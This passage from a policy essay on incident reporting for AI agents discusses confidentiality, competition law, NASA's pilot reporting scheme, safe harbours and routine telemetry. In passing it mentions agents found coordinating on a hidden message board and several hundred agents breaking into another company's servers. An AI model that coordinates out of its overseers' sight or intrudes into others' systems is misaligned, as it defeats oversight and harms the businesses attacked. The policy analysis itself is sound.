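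**Reputation.** Companies also worry that a confidential report won't stay confidential. According to Gal-Or and Ghose, the security company Next Generation Software Services claimed in 2003 that CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government, had passed the company's findings to third parties, including potential competitors. The company cut its ties with the centre.

An activity log may contain trade secrets, such as the instructions and methods that make a company's agent better than its rivals'. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that gives its logs to an exchange would want an enforceable promise of confidentiality.

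**Customer confidentiality.** ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, describes a software company whose agent works for many business customers. The company has to compare activity across customers' accounts to notice an intruder moving from one to another. But each customer's contract may set its own rules on how long the company can keep the records and who may see them.

**Competition law.** Competitors that exchange current prices or business plans may break competition law, even if they want the data for safety. Under US guidance written for health care but widely followed elsewhere, an exchange was normally legally safe if a third party collected the data, the figures were more than three months old, and each statistic combined data from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than 25%. US authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023.

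Figures that old could help calibrate a simulation but would come too late to stop a price spiral. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models run most prominent agents, could not have met the 25% limit by themselves, because when three companies supply all the data, at least one must supply a third or more. A report that agents misread dates on a certain website is much less of a problem, because it needn't include any prices.

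### Reasons to record less and look less

ICLE argues that unclear law also discourages companies from recording data. The US Federal Trade Commission has penalised companies both for monitoring too little and for keeping too much data. It acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and ordered the alcohol delivery company Drizly to delete data it no longer needed. Excessive logging can cause a privacy violation that leads directly to a lawsuit, while security failures caused by missing logs are often hard to trace. A cautious company therefore logs little beyond what the law explicitly requires.

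Small companies have the most reason to withhold data. A legal review that costs €50,000 adds €5 to each booking at a start-up that handles 10,000 a year, but only half a cent at a company that handles ten million. ICLE's evidence for this effect is indirect, because it concerns the cost of privacy rules in general. It cites a study that found EU data-protection law drove about a third of apps from Google's app store. Small companies may also keep poor logs because they lack engineers. ICLE wants NIST, the US standards agency, to define which telemetry is necessary for security, who should have access to it and how long companies should keep it. This would help whether the obstacle is legal costs or a lack of engineers.

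A legal duty to report can leave faults unfixed if it covers only what a company already knows. In the model, suppose that a company has to search its logs to find a fault, and that finding and fixing it is worth 2 to the company after the cost of the search. Without a duty to report, the company searches, fixes the fault and keeps quiet. With a well-enforced duty, it would gain 2 from the search but lose 3 by reporting, so it does better not to search. Other companies learn nothing in either case, but under the duty the fault also remains. A safe harbour that cut the loss from reporting to 1 would make it worthwhile for the company to search and report.

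US crash reporting already makes companies with better telemetry look worse. Companies also use gaps in the rules, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting security breaches, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

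A reporting duty therefore works better with a duty to keep specified records. An inspector can easily see that a company lacks those records, but would find it much harder to prove that the company knew about an incident and hid it. Lawmakers could also offer the safe harbour only to companies that kept the records.

### NASA's reporting scheme for pilots

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into the mountains of northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The following year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a programme for pilots and others to report hazards and their own mistakes. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that the programme failed because aviation groups distrusted the FAA. They believed the agency had manipulated or left out data from an earlier cooperative study of near collisions.

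In 1976 the FAA brought in the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run the scheme. NASA processed the reports as follows:

1. It checked each report for crimes and accidents, and sent any that it found to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.
2. An analyst read each of the other reports and phoned the reporter if anything was unclear, which happened with about one report in six.
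3. NASA returned the part of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and removed other identifying details. It aimed to finish this within 72 hours.
4. It entered the anonymous version in a database and destroyed the original after 45 days.
5. It searched the database for patterns and sent out alerts. One of these led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery when wet.

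In return, the FAA waived penalties for most violations. The current waiver, as NASA describes it, covers only inadvertent violations. The pilot must file the report within ten days and must not have been found guilty of another violation in the previous five years.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, which Wei and Heim attribute to confidentiality, protection from enforcement, and the FAA's early work to win over the industry. NASA also runs a close copy for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some of the 23 left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted custodian and a promise of confidentiality are therefore not enough to make companies share data, though they may be necessary.

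The reporting scheme for pilots is hard to copy for AI companies. Removing a name protects one pilot among many thousands, but most readers could guess which company had filed a report about several hundred agents breaking into another company's servers. Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to take away. An AI company may worry more about private lawsuits, and a regulator can't protect it from those without a new law.

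A closer equivalent would let individual employees report. The on-call staff who found the agents' message board at OpenAI in June 2026 could then have told an outside body without waiting for the company to decide. But Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs some of its other reporting programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's scheme. But SAFE omits the waiver of penalties and relies instead on the existing habit of sharing in cybersecurity. Another Nvidia executive said there had been "very little pushback" from companies. That is mildly encouraging, though supporting a draft is much easier for a company than filing a report.

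### Whether immunity lets companies off too lightly

Under the original immunity, a single report filed on time protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish this protection because the agency had come to believe it prevented proper enforcement. Pilots' groups objected, and Bond settled for a compromise.

If a company could escape the consequences of an AI agent's harmful failure by reporting it, its customers could bear the loss, and the company would have less reason to prevent such failures. There is some evidence that fear of consequences helps prevent failures. Wei and Heim cite a study finding that laws requiring companies to report security breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful.

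One reply is that a safe harbour can protect a company's report without excusing the incident it describes. According to the law firm Shackelford, the FAA's waiver removes the penalty but doesn't prevent a formal finding that the pilot broke the rules. A law for AI agents could similarly bar regulators from using a company's report as evidence against it. Ana could still sue the start-up over her ticket, and a regulator could still act on the airline's logs.

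This seems the better design, but it gives companies less reason to report. In the model, if the narrow safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting only to 2, an exchange that publishes most of its findings still fails. A legal duty with a penalty above 20 would work, so narrow protection makes more sense as part of a legal duty than in a voluntary scheme.

Wei and Heim suggest separate schemes for learning and for holding companies to account, since few schemes attempt both. Companies could be required to report serious harm to a regulator, with limited protection, and to send near misses to an independent body that can't punish them. Testing safe harbours, as GovAI proposes, could show how much protection companies need before they report candidly.

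### Researchers, customers, insurers and platforms

Outside researchers can report faults that a company would prefer to hide, but many companies' terms of service forbid common research methods, such as automated data collection. Stanford CRFM proposes that each developer promise not to sue researchers who follow the developer's published rules. It also proposes that developers pay rewards for reports of a wider range of faults, since many existing reward programmes cover only security. If outside researchers raised the chance of exposing an unreported fault from one in ten to one in three, the penalty in the model would need to exceed 9 instead of 30.

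One company's promise doesn't bind the others, though. A researcher who wanted to see how the start-up's agent handles a failed search might need permission from the start-up, the AI company and the airline.

Large customers can require reporting in their contracts. Wei and Heim note that White House memoranda in 2024 required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies. The Trump administration replaced those memoranda in 2025. In the model, a company accepts such a condition if the contract is worth more than 3 to it. The condition binds only the customer's suppliers, so a government contract wouldn't affect a start-up that sells only to travellers.

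An insurer could offer lower premiums to companies that keep full logs and report incidents. It would see claims from many companies and might notice if they all involved the same model. But its customers would have a reason to hide near misses if reporting them could raise their premiums, and the insurer might not want to share its findings with competitors. Gordon and colleagues mention government-subsidised insurance as a possible incentive but leave it to later research. They warn that badly designed incentives could encourage security breaches.

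An airline or card network that admits only identified agents can check for a valid identifier on every request, whereas a regulator has to discover that a company failed to report an incident. If access is worth more to a start-up than the cost of compliance, it will comply without any threat of a fine. The airline can't check in the same way whether the start-up hid an incident, so making access conditional on compliance works better for identifiers than for incident reports.

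### Whether incident reports bring routine data with them

Most of these incentives would do little to help someone simulate many agents, because they encourage incident reports and a simulation needs data on how agents ordinarily behave. Even NASA's two million reports can't show how often a given mistake occurs, because people choose whether to report and the reports don't include a count of flights.

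Companies also have less reason to share routine data than incident reports. A single report about misread dates is useful to competitors by itself. From a month of the start-up's ordinary logs, they would learn little about safety but a lot about its business. A regulator needs many companies to contribute at once, because if half of all companies share their logs and companies deal with each other at random, only a quarter of interactions will have records from both sides.

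Data from volunteers can also change for reasons unrelated to the activity they describe. The volume of data shared through the US cyber-sharing programme rose more than twelvefold between 2022 and 2024, mainly because one large contributor joined. Anyone who used those figures to calibrate a simulation of cyberattacks would have seen a sharp rise in attacks that may not have happened.

Many US airlines record how their aircraft fly on every trip and analyse the data under a programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. The FAA generally promises not to use data from approved programmes to punish the airline or its crews. Airlines also have their own reasons to take part, because they can use the records to find worn parts and wasted fuel.

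AI companies could start in a similar way, with the logs they already keep to find faults. Every day, software could use those logs to count failed searches and completed tasks and to measure waiting times, at little extra cost. Companies might want to publish some of these figures. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation more because the government knows how safe flying is per mile. To advertise a rate of one wrong booking in 10,000, a travel company would have to count all the bookings its AI agents made, as well as the mistakes.
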